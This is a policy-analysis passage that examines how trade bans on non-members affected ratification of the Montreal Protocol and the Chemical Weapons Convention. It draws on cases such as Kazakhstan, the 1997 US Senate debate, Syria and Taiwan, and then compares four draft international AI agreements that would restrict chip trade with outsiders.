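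It is hard to tell how much each part of the treaty encouraged research into substitutes. Limits on CFCs would have created demand for substitutes even without a trade ban. The ban made worldwide demand more likely, which would have made research more attractive. National taxes also helped. The American tax on CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995, and by the mid-1990s it had tripled the price of many of the chemicals.

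Some of the savings came from outside the chemical industry. In 1989 DuPont predicted that methods using no fluorocarbons, such as cleaning with water, would replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it raised that prediction to 49 per cent. Electronics companies often found that the new cleaning methods cost less than the old ones.

Producers' interests explain much of why rich countries joined. American companies expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits. Companies developing substitutes wanted more countries to need them. Much of the Fund's money also went to buy equipment, chemicals and expertise from firms in the countries that paid into it, which must have made their contributions easier to justify to their parliaments. But none of this would have persuaded the owner of a small foam workshop in India, who had to pay for new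 equipment and had no substitutes to sell.

### The HCFC ban and Kazakhstan

The protocol was amended several times, and governments had to decide each time whether to ratify. The ban on trading HCFCs with non-parties, for example, began in January 2004. If fear of losing trade drives ratification, countries should have hurried to ratify in the years before the ban.

The Copenhagen Amendment, which first put limits on HCFCs, gained 27 parties in the two years to September 1999, bringing its total to 99 by DeSombre's count. But the London Amendment gained 20 over the same period, although its trade bans were already in force. Countries were apparently working through a backlog of amendments, whether the deadline for avoiding a trade ban had passed or was still ahead. A jump in Copenhagen ratifications in 2002 and 2003 would be better evidence that the ban led countries to ratify, but these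 figures stop in 1999.

Kazakhstan is a more direct case. It ratified the Protocol in August 1998 and the London Amendment in July 2001 but stayed out of the Copenhagen Amendment. In 2010 the parties adopted *Decision XXII/17*, which notes that Kazakhstan was the only country with industrial-country obligations still outside the Copenhagen Amendment and that this prevented it from trading HCFCs with parties. The parties urged Kazakhstan to ratify all the amendments so that it could trade. It ratified the Copenhagen and Montreal amendments on 28 June 2011.

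Events happened in the order one would expect if the ban had worked, but it had been in force for more than seven years by then, so any effect was slow. Public criticism from the other parties may have mattered as much as the lost trade.

Kazakhstan also had help with its costs. It couldn't draw on the Multilateral Fund, because the treaty didn't class it as a developing country. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund that helped former communist countries, approved about $6 million for it, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/13*. In 1997 the OECD reported that the facility would finance more projects once the remaining eligible countries joined the Protocol, so the prospect of funding may have influenced Kazakhstan's decision to join in 1998. The funding explains the 2011 ratification less well, because it was for chemicals other than HCFCs and methyl bromide.

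Ratifying did not bring Kazakhstan into compliance. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/12* puts its HCFC consumption for 2011 at 90.75 tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone, against a limit of 9.9. An HCFC does at most 11 per cent as much damage as the same weight of the standard CFC, so the unweighted amount was at least 825 tonnes. Kazakhstan may have imported some of this late in the year, when doing so was legal. It must have either imported the rest despite the ban or made it domestically.

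The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIX/14* records that Kazakhstan was still over its limits under the Protocol in 2015 and 2016. By then it had ratified every amendment in force, so the non-party trade ban no longer applied to it.

### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment gives non-parties much longer to prepare. Its limits on HFCs took effect in 2019, but the trade ban, contained in its changes to Article 4, takes effect only on 1 January 2033, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal*.

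By January 2026, 172 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, seven years before the ban was due. The amendment needed 20 ratifications to take effect and had them more than a year early, according to a briefing from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025* lists Saudi Arabia and Pakistan among that year's new members. Their limits don't begin until 2028. Nepal and Mauritania also joined in 2025, although the schedule they accepted had started in 2024.

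The trade ban was still so far off that it probably wasn't needed to bring these countries in. It could have had some influence, since a company that builds an air-conditioner factory in 2025 expects to be running it in 2033. But governments had already ratified four earlier amendments to the same treaty, and developing countries had reason to expect that the Fund would help with this one too. The behavior of the countries that have not joined will be a better test of the ban as 2033 approaches.

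The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment in September 2022, with the support of more than 20 Republican senators. Congress had already passed a law to cut HFCs, which President Trump had signed. American companies therefore faced cuts whether or not the Senate approved the amendment, and ratification added little to their costs. If the United States had stayed out, they would eventually have lost the right to trade HFCs with members. This gave senators a reason to approve the amendment, though the vote doesn't show how many of them had it in mind. The trade ban is less likely to explain the law itself, which was passed more than a decade before any trade was at risk and already committed the country to most of the cost of joining.

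### Smuggled CFCs

Smuggling shows how hard it was to control trade in these chemicals. The OECD cites an estimate that illegal trade reached 20,000 tonnes a year in the 1990s. That is nearly three times what India used in 1994 and one and a half times what South Korea used. DeSombre reports industry estimates that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use may have come from the black market.

Some smugglers declared that a shipment was only passing through the United States on its way to another country, then unloaded it there instead. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were legal to trade and hard to tell apart from new ones. Much of the demand came from drivers. Converting a car's air conditioning to use a substitute cost between $200 and $800, while a garage could refill the old system with illegal CFCs for much less.

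Most of these CFCs went to rich member countries that had ended their own production, and much of the supply probably came from Russia, also a member. The 20,000 tonnes therefore don't measure how well members enforced the ban on trade with non-parties. But members depended on customs officers to enforce both that ban and the rules these smugglers broke. If smugglers could get that much into the United States and Europe, they could probably have supplied a small country outside the treaty that wanted the chemicals and had no reason to stop them.

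DeSombre expected the black market to fade. Large industrial users avoided it because seized CFCs were often impure and because they didn't want trouble with the tax authorities. Smuggling also weakened the threat to a non-party's CFC supplies much more than the threat to its exports, since the countries that bought its refrigerators could still refuse them at the border.

Enforcement is still a problem. Unexpected emissions of one of the main CFCs led the treaty's members to identify weaknesses in its institutions, according to the campaign group EIA's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025). The problems they examined included illegal production and trade.

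### What the ban could and couldn't do alone

The OECD judged in 1997 that it was "impossible to disaggregate" the importance of the different factors. Better data might not have solved this. Suppose joining costs a country 10, while avoiding the trade ban and receiving the Fund's money are worth 6 each. The country joins because the two together are worth 12, but it would stay out if either were missing. Since both are necessary, there is no sensible way to say what share of the decision is due to the ban. If joining costs only 4, either is enough, and removing the ban alone would make no difference.

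Korea is the country most likely to have stayed out longer without the ban, because the available money fell well short of its costs and the ban put so much of its export trade at risk. But its electronics makers might have dropped CFCs anyway to satisfy foreign customers, and the government might then have joined because it had little to lose.

The trade ban was clearly not enough for China and India. They knew about it for years, kept building up their own industries and joined only after the members had agreed to pay. The OECD reaches a similar conclusion about countries with large domestic economies that could supply themselves. Money might have brought China and India in without any ban, since they had asked for money and technology.

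For the many small countries that made no CFCs, the ban was a good reason to join, but joining also cost them little and brought them aid. Some would probably have joined without the ban, though more slowly. The ban mattered more to them once China and India had joined, so its effect on small countries depended partly on the money that had brought those two in.

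## Why countries joined the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, so the effect of its trade ban is easier to separate from the effect of offers of money. Military motives make the ban's effect harder to isolate, because some states want chemical weapons or want their enemies to think they have them. The best evidence that the ban influenced a government comes from the United States, which had already decided to give up its own chemical weapons.

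### The American debate of 1997

The United States signed the Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not vote on it until April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 April, Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that staying out would expose American chemical companies to international sanctions. He said the United States had itself insisted on those sanctions to punish countries that did not ratify. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Department of Commerce, told the committee that allies in the treaty would have to restrict their trade with the United States.

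Eight days later, according to the Congressional Record (1997), a senator from Massachusetts said that if the United States rejected the treaty, its chemical industry would lose about $600 million a year out of $60 billion in exports, as well as thousands of jobs. He attributed the estimate only to "many in the industry" and did not explain how it was calculated. The figure is consistent with a 1996 letter in which the heads of 53 chemical companies warned that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales.

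The industry's $600 million estimate was only 1 per cent of its exports, but even that is hard to derive from the treaty. The Schedule 2 ban was still three years away, members could go on buying Schedule 3 chemicals from non-members, and hardly anyone trades Schedule 1 chemicals. Biden expected the Schedule 2 rules to cover fewer than 35 American facilities. To account for the full $600 million, those facilities would have to export an average of more than $17 million of the chemicals each. That is possible, but the industry was probably also counting customers who would go elsewhere because they no longer considered American suppliers reliable, a worry the Massachusetts senator also raised.

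Opponents mostly did not dispute the figure but argued that the treaty would hurt other companies. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, said that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which supported the treaty, represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. Senator James Inhofe suggested that strict rules might suit large companies because small ones would struggle to follow them. Frederick Webber, the association's president, pointed out that a third of its members had sales of less than $100 million.

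The opponents also complained about paperwork. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) cites a Commerce Department estimate that companies would need between 2.9 and 9 hours to report on each chemical. Even if 8,000 companies each spent nine hours on one chemical, that would come to 72,000 hours, or about a year's work for 36 people. Their wages would be tiny next to $600 million in exports. The opponents had a better argument when they warned that companies could lose trade secrets to foreign inspectors, since the value of those secrets is much harder to estimate than the cost of paperwork.

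Some critics thought the industry had a different commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that companies supported the treaty because they hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges shameful. In a letter to the Senate that week, his board argued that the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing, and didn't mention any loss of export sales.

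The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. Since 34 votes would have blocked it, the threat to exports was decisive only if it won over at least eight senators. Senators had plenty of other reasons to vote yes. Supporters had accepted 28 conditions to reassure doubters, and Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president in 1996, endorsed the treaty the day before the vote. Congress had also voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons and start destroying the stockpile, so joining required the military to give up very little. The trade ban may have changed the result, but the record shows only that supporters thought it was worth using as an argument.

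In its advice to chemical companies after the vote, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro ranked trade restrictions as a less serious concern than inspections and the loss of trade secrets (FindLaw, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*). But the United States was by then a member, so the ban affected only its companies' trade with the countries still outside. Staying out would have put their far more valuable trade with members at risk.

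### Did membership jump when the ban began?

A chapter by Keith Wilson, an OPCW official, in Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists the number of members at the end of each year. The last column below shows the share of remaining non-members that joined that year, a rough version of the hazard rate used in the statistical studies. It assumes 194 possible members in every year, which is the number of members in July 2005 plus the 24 United Nations members that had not yet joined.

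| Year | Countries joining | Members at end of period | Share of outsiders joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 28 | 47 | 16% |
| 1996 | 20 | 67 | 14% |
| 1997 | 38 | 105 | 30% |
| 1998 | 16 | 121 | 18% |
| 1999 | 8 | 129 | 11% |
| 2000 | 12 | 141 | 18% |
| 2001 | 4 | 145 | 8% |
| 2002 | 3 | 148 | 6% |
| 2003 | 10 | 158 | 22% |
| 2004 | 9 | 167 | 25% |
| 2005, to July | 3 | 170 | 11% |

More countries joined in 1997 than in any other year. The treaty took effect on 29 April, and 20 of that year's 38 new members joined before then. Governments had known the date for months, because the treaty was due to start 180 days after the 65th ratification, which Hungary supplied in late 1996. Those that joined in time could help set up the OPCW from the beginning. Fear of losing trade is a less likely reason for joining by then, since the only trade ban due to start that day covered Schedule 1 chemicals.

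A smaller increase in new members came in 2000, when the Schedule 2 ban began. Twelve countries joined that year, compared with eight the year before and four the year after. Four of the twelve had never signed the treaty. Only one such country had joined in each of the previous two years, and none did in the next two. This is what one would expect if the ban had led a few countries to join sooner.

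The ban's effect was small at best. If 2000 had matched the average of the years on either side, six countries would have joined instead of twelve. The ban might therefore explain why six countries joined, or more likely why they joined when they did. Wilson's yearly totals don't show how many of the twelve joined before the ban began on 29 April, or whether any countries joined in the 1990s because they expected the ban.

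The rise in 2003 had less to do with chemicals. Ten countries joined that year, including Andorra, Belize, Palau, São Tomé and Príncipe, Timor-Leste and Tonga, none of which had much of a chemical industry to protect. In October the OPCW's Executive Council adopted an action plan to bring in every remaining country by 2007, but with only ten weeks left in the year, most of the ten had probably already decided to join.

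Small countries like these often had no objection to the treaty, but nobody in government had found time to deal with it. The OPCW held regional workshops and helped officials draft the necessary laws. Wilson reports that the OPCW made 17 visits to individual countries between 2003 and 2005, after which nine joined and the other eight began preparing to join. The visits don't fully explain these results, because the OPCW went first to the countries that seemed most willing.

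Other pressures to join increased at the same time. Governments were signing counter-terrorism treaties after the attacks of September 2001. In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council ordered every state to outlaw the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to terrorists and other private groups. A country that had to write such laws anyway could join the Convention with little extra work. The European Union also decided in 2003 to put non-proliferation clauses in its cooperation agreements with other countries, which gave those countries a trade reason to join, separate from the Convention's own trade ban.

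The treaty against landmines doesn't ban trade in civilian goods with outsiders, yet it had 145 parties by mid-2005, a little over six years after it took effect, compared with about 150 for the Chemical Weapons Convention at the same age. Most countries will apparently give up a weapon they don't much want if enough others do so and diplomats keep asking. The landmine treaty did much worse than the Convention with the major military powers, since the United States, Russia and China all stayed out.

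### Syria, Angola and Myanmar

Shortly before the Schedule 2 ban began, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, predicted that "automatic economic penalties" would cut countries that wanted chemical weapons off from useful chemicals. The article named five countries outside the treaty that probably had such weapons: Egypt, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria.

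None of the five joined in the next three years. Libya joined in 2004, after promising the United States and Britain that it would give up its weapons programmes. Iraq joined after the 2003 invasion removed its government. Syria did not join until 2013, and Egypt and North Korea still have not joined.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Syria asked to join the Convention, and inspectors were at work by October. Syria declared a stockpile of more than 1,300 metric tons of chemical agents and ingredients, according to Costanzi.

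By then the ban had applied to Syria for 13 years without persuading it to join, while the threat of force got it to join within weeks. The ban also hadn't kept Syria from having a large arsenal, though Syria may have bought many of the ingredients before the ban began.

Syria's membership had some value even though Syria broke the rules. Costanzi cites a Berlin think tank's count of 1,444 deaths, most of them at Ghouta, in 38 chemical attacks before Syria joined, and 517 deaths in 311 attacks afterwards. Average deaths per attack fell from 38 to fewer than two. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, but it remained a member.

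Angola and Myanmar joined in 2015, 15 years after the Schedule 2 trade ban took effect. If losing that trade had troubled them much, they would probably have joined sooner. Angola had been recovering from a long civil war, and in 2005 Wilson already thought it was likely to join early. OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) shows that nine years after joining, Angola had only partly written the treaty's prohibitions into its own law. Its government seems to have been in no hurry to protect its chemical trade.

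Myanmar signed the Convention in 1993 but did not ratify it for 22 years. After Cambodia joined in 2005, Myanmar was the only member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that had not joined. OPCW and United Nations officials visited the country together. When Myanmar ratified, its government was trying to improve relations with Western countries and attract investment. It also faced an allegation about a chemical weapons factory, and a law student's post for the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy notes that it had recently jailed journalists for reporting on it. Joining would have helped with all of this, but it would be a guess to say that Myanmar also joined because of chemical imports.

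### The four states still outside

The four holdouts that the OPCW lists stay out for different reasons, and the trade ban is a weak answer to each of them.

South Sudan became independent only in 2011 and has been at war for much of the time since. It has little chemical industry and no known chemical weapons, so the ban hardly burdens it, but joining would hardly burden it either. It seems to be a later case of the same kind as the countries that joined around 2003, except that its government has had even more urgent things to do.

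North Korea probably has a large stockpile of chemical weapons. Several governments blamed it for the 2017 killing of Kim Jong Nam, its leader's half-brother, with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia. When Sweden raised the Convention on the European Union's behalf in late 2003, North Korean officials said they supported the Convention's aims but would not join in the current circumstances. According to Wilson, they worried that other countries would misuse challenge inspections, which any member can demand at short notice and only a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop. United Nations sanctions have since cut off much of North Korea's legal trade, so the Convention's trade ban adds little.

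Egypt's refusal to join the Convention is tied to Israel's. The Arab League once linked joining the Convention to Israel's joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most of the League's members later joined the Convention anyway, but Egypt kept arguing that the Middle East should give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together. If Egypt gave up the chemical option alone, it would lose a bargaining chip with Israel and get nothing from Israel in return, and easier access to thiodiglycol would hardly make up for that.

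Israel says it has not ratified the convention because of its security and regional tensions. Wilson thinks the reasons in the Middle East are almost entirely political, because modern conventional weapons are more useful there and any chemical attack would provoke an overwhelming response. But the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy post argues that a state can benefit from its enemies' uncertainty about whether it has chemical weapons. Members have to declare what they have and let inspectors check. Israel probably also worries about challenge inspections, which can target any site, because it has never opened its nuclear programme to full international inspection.

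Of the four, Israel has by far the most chemical trade to lose. The size of the loss is uncertain, but if Israel lost the same 1 per cent as in the American estimate, it would lose roughly $10 million a year for each billion dollars of its chemical exports. Some firms would lose a much larger share and others nothing. An Israeli company could also get around the ban by making a Schedule 2 chemical at a plant in a member country. Israel would then lose the jobs, but the company would keep its customers. Israel spends tens of billions of dollars a year on defence, so losses of this size are unlikely to change its government's mind about a security question.

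Members also enforce the ban unevenly. According to the OPCW, only 138 of the 193 members had fully outlawed the activities that the treaty forbids with scheduled chemicals, including Schedule 2 trade with non-parties, by July 2024. Another 12 had done so in part. The large chemical producers, such as China, Germany and India, have these laws, so the gaps probably matter little for direct sales. They matter more if a buyer sets up a front company in a member country that has no law against passing the goods on.

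### Taiwan

Taiwan has a large chemical industry and exports goods worldwide, so both treaties' trade bans could hurt it. It can't avoid them by joining, because the United Nations Secretary-General receives ratifications for both treaties, and the United Nations has recognised only the government in Beijing as representing China since 1971. The bans can still give Taiwan a reason to follow the treaties' rules.

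Taiwan followed the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs without belonging to the treaty. The Protocol's equivalence clause exempts non-parties that comply, but it is awkward to apply to Taiwan because it refers to a "State not party", and most parties do not recognise Taiwan as a state. A meeting of the parties, including China, would also have to approve the exemption. The parties could instead argue that a ban on trade with non-party states doesn't cover Taiwan, which would let them keep trading without settling its status.

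The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't offer even this imperfect exemption, so members that treat Taiwan as a non-party must refuse it Schedule 2 chemicals even if it follows the convention's rules. They can still sell it Schedule 3 chemicals with end-use certificates, which matters a good deal to Taiwan because it makes most of the world's advanced computer chips. Chipmakers use one Schedule 3 chemical, phosphorus oxychloride, to add phosphorus to silicon. The members considered a full ban on Schedule 3 sales to non-parties but never adopted it. Such a ban would have threatened Taiwan's chip industry and the members that buy its chips.

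### Chemical trade and the wish for the weapon

The Convention's trade ban seems to affect states more if they trade heavily in the listed chemicals. Whether a state then joins depends on how much it wants chemical weapons, or wants others to be unsure whether it has them. The United States traded heavily in the chemicals and had no further use for the weapons, and it joined. Israel also trades in the chemicals but thinks its security is at stake, and it has stayed out for more than thirty years. Tonga had neither trade nor security concerns and joined once diplomats took an interest.

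The evidence is fairly strong that the ban does not bring in states with serious security reasons to stay out. For years it failed to bring in any of the five suspected possessors named in 2000, or Israel. A ban on chemicals these countries needed more might have worked better, but the members were never willing to try one.

There is much less evidence that the ban leads states that trade a lot and don't want chemical weapons to join. The evidence is one Senate debate, in which trade was one argument among several, and a handful of extra members in 2000. Most countries with large chemical industries had already joined by then, perhaps because they expected the ban or perhaps because they wanted the treaty. The ideal test would be a big chemical exporter that had no interest in chemical weapons and stayed out until the ban began to hurt its trade. Taiwan comes closest, but it isn't allowed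 to join.

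## Draft AI agreements that cut off outsiders

At least four proposals for governing AI internationally would restrict trade with countries that don't join. Three would restrict only what members sell to those countries, while the fourth would also restrict what members buy from them.

The oldest draft agreement comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023). *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards on civilian AI. The idea comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. National governments act on the results, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short.

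*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty restricts what nuclear material and processing equipment can be exported to countries that have not satisfied international inspectors. The agreement would restrict exports of the most advanced AI chips in the same way, and a new International AI Agency would set the rules and check compliance.

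The other two proposals would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a full treaty text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that such a system would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a version for a coalition led by the United States and China. Both would forbid training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities under inspection.

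### What members could not buy or sell

All four proposals would restrict exports of AI chips, but they cover very different amounts of trade. Belfield's ban would apply only to large quantities of the newest data-centre chips and to the most advanced equipment for making them. He and his co-authors estimated that such chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips overall. A country outside the agreement could still import chips for its phones, cars and hospitals.

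The superintelligence drafts go much further. Members would normally refuse to sell an outsider any AI chips or chipmaking equipment. They would also need permission to sell it ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It leaves open whether selling a finished phone counts as selling the chip inside. The Montreal Protocol settled the same question with its list of products. If phones and cars count, officials could severely damage an outsider's economy by withholding permission, and members would lose much business too.

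Only Trager and colleagues would also restrict imports. Members would refuse relevant AI products unless every country in the supply chain had a certificate, so an outsider's AI companies could lose most of their foreign customers.

In its broadest form, this rule would cover any product that a company developed using AI from an uncertified country. It resembles the Montreal Protocol's proposed ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, which the members dropped because it was too hard to enforce. If an engineer in a certified country used a model from an uncertified country to design a pump, nothing in the finished pump would reveal this. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they mention techniques for tracing where digital files came from. Those techniques might trace a model or a video, but not the pump. The import ban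 would work better against easily recognised products, such as foreign chatbots.

Restrictions on cloud access are looser. Belfield proposes that cloud companies report large computing jobs to the government. Under Trager and colleagues' licensing plan, large data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI firms, so a firm from an uncertified country would presumably need a licence from elsewhere. According to the notes from If Anyone Builds It, outsiders could rent chips in member countries, because inspectors there would check that nobody used them for banned training. Members could later ban such rentals, or stop outsiders from using AI models through a developer's service.

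Letting outsiders rent members' chips gives them less reason to join, but also less reason to build their own chip industries. Members keep control of the chips and can cut off access at any time.

### Who would enforce the restrictions

In the simplest version of Trager and colleagues' plan, each government decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In a stronger version, a country can be certified only if its own laws contain the restrictions. Enforcement then continues unless the government changes the law. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol worked similarly.

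The stronger version would be harder to launch. Trager and colleagues also warn that if an important market left, other countries might follow until only the weaker version, or no agreement at all, remained. But Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments support the stronger version, because the student participants did best when those who voted to link trade to contributions also had to contribute.

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. This evidence is weaker than it seems if many of those treaties were ordinary trade agreements, which countries join because they want the trade.

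### Outsiders that comply

Trager and colleagues would treat any country without a certificate as an outsider. A country that follows the rules can get one, so their plan needs no separate equivalence clause. Belfield's agreement would require a country to take part in the new agency and to satisfy it. Under both plans, a member that broke the rules could lose access to chips.

The superintelligence drafts treat any state that has not joined as an outsider. Officials could approve a sale to an outsider, but the chip rules give outsiders no right to an exemption, even if they comply. Both texts also allow only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The drafters may have excluded outsiders for the same reason as the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, since compliance would be hard to check without inspectors.

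### When the bans would start and what members would get

Belfield's ban would cut off countries outside the agency only after governments had put other controls in place. They would first set up a registry of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then track who was responsible for each chip, audit suppliers at random and require security features on the chips. This order makes sense because a ban that smugglers can easily evade puts little pressure on anyone.

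The treaty from If Anyone Builds It has no waiting period for its chip ban, although members would have 120 days to register their large groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. It also has no article on how many countries must ratify before it takes effect, which a real treaty would need to attract its first members. Its drafters call the text illustrative and acknowledge that they aren't experts in international law. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement.

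Members would mainly gain the right to buy and own chips. Trager and colleagues also propose practical help, such as inspecting AI companies for governments that lack the staff to do it. They cite Kyrgyzstan, where experts from four countries provided training after an aviation audit in 2016. This help is useful, but it is much less than the Multilateral Fund offered.

The superintelligence drafts would also let members sabotage or bomb any country's facilities, as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Joining would let a country own chips under inspection without fear of such an attack. If countries joined, it would therefore be hard to tell how much the trade ban had contributed to their decision.

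| Proposal | Goods | Direction | Outsiders | Equivalence clause | Start of ban | Benefits for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | AI chips and other inputs, models, products made using AI | Imports and exports | Countries without a certificate | Not needed, since compliance earns a certificate | When governments adopt the rules | Trade with other members, help with regulation |
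| Belfield | Large quantities of the newest AI chips, the most advanced chipmaking equipment | Exports | Countries outside the agency or not found compliant | No, countries must also take part | Last of four phases | Access to chips, a share in AI's benefits |
| If Anyone Builds It | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; other advanced chips need permission | Exports | Non-parties | None | When the treaty takes effect | Chips under inspection, protection from attack |
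| Scher and colleagues | Same as above | Exports | Non-parties | None in the chip rules | No delay in the chip rules, but the agreement could be staged | Same as above |

### Joining, building a chip industry and leaving

The superintelligence drafts treat chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips, even between members. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but before an equipment sale, officials would have to consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require both the United States and China to approve each sale.

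The notes from *If Anyone Builds It* explain that AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while chipmaking equipment can keep producing new ones for much longer. A country could join an agreement, build a chip supply chain with other members' help, and then withdraw.

Suppose AI chips last four years and a member imports 100,000 of them a year, so it has 400,000 in use. If it leaves and the other members stop selling it chips, it will have 200,000 after two years and none after four. If it had bought chipmaking equipment and could make 100,000 chips a year, it would still have 400,000 after four years, provided it could get materials and spare parts.

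The AI drafts therefore avoid a weakness of the Montreal Protocol, which only discouraged sales of CFC technology to outsiders.

The treaty from If Anyone Builds It would also make leaving difficult. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment under supervision. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse to comply, but the other members would then have up to a year's warning. The treaty's notes cite North Korea, which got nuclear weapons despite having once belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

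These controls would also burden honest members. Chipmakers regularly buy new machines, and under Scher and colleagues' rules either the United States or China could block a purchase. South Korea and Japan might hesitate to join on those terms, and an export ban would be much weaker without them.

### The countries that make AI chips

Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines TSMC relies on to print tiny circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips also need. These figures come from If Anyone Builds It.

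According to Belfield, the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He argues that their trade is easier to control than nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods that governments restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

An export ban on the newest AI chips might need only these five members, because the other countries have few comparable chips to sell. The earlier example of 100 equal states needed 70.

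An import ban would need different members. It would hurt an outsider only if the members were important customers for its AI products, so the United States, the European Union and China would matter more than Taiwan.

China is also the biggest gap in a ban run by the five suppliers, because its emerging chip industry already makes some notable AI chips. If China stayed outside and increased production, it could supply other outsiders, as China and India might have done with CFCs. Scher and colleagues would close this gap by making China a founding member, but that would create a problem with Taiwan.

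### Taiwan without a seat

An AI agreement would need Taiwan's cooperation, but Taiwan probably could not join either superintelligence agreement as a state. It can't join the chemical treaties, and China, which would have a seat on the council running each AI agreement, would almost certainly oppose letting Taiwan ratify.

As an outsider, Taiwan would have no obligation to stop selling chips to other outsiders, but members would normally have to refuse to sell Taiwan the machines its chip factories need. Enforcing this would endanger the members' own main source of advanced processors, so the threat is hardly credible. Members could ask the agreement's officials for permission to keep selling, but under Scher and colleagues' rules China could veto the request.

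China might argue instead that its own membership already covers Taiwan. China would then have to declare chips and factories it doesn't control, and Taiwan would have to accept inspections arranged in China's name, which it would be very unlikely to do.

An equivalence clause could solve this problem if it covered territories as well as states and if China could not veto an exemption. Trager and colleagues' certificates might work similarly, since their plan doesn't depend on a treaty and an independent non-profit organisation could run it. They also consider making the organisation a United Nations agency, which would probably exclude Taiwan again. The World Trade Organization is another model, since it admits separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined as one in 2002.

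Belfield's agreement may not need any of these solutions at first. It would build on American-led export controls, which Taiwan already cooperates with and could keep applying under its own laws.

### Why would the United States and China start?

A trade ban can give outsiders a reason to join an existing agreement, but it gives the United States and China little reason to start one. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. They also acknowledge that under such an agreement the United States would give up its technological lead, impose costs on its companies and risk revealing secrets to inspectors.

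They reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments already take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those in the nuclear industry. Neither the United States nor China could solve the problem alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

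This reply doesn't depend on the trade ban. If both governments were that worried, they would want an agreement anyway and would use the ban mainly against other countries. The ban would not persuade them if they weren't that worried. Even two very worried governments might refuse to stop if each suspected the other of cheating, so the draft lets both countries run their own checks and veto important decisions.

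In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start with a limited agreement on minimum standards and use trade policy to draw in the rest. Countries would accept this more easily because they could keep developing AI. Trager and his colleagues exclude systems that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, which they think need a separate approach. This makes agreement easier still, but leaves out the systems that rival governments probably fear most.

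Belfield expects his proposed agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of the general hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to existing chip controls, and American fears of spying. He argues that current controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his chip agreement would at least let it buy them again if it could prove that it followed the rules. This is his response to the possible objection that the agreement would antagonise China further.

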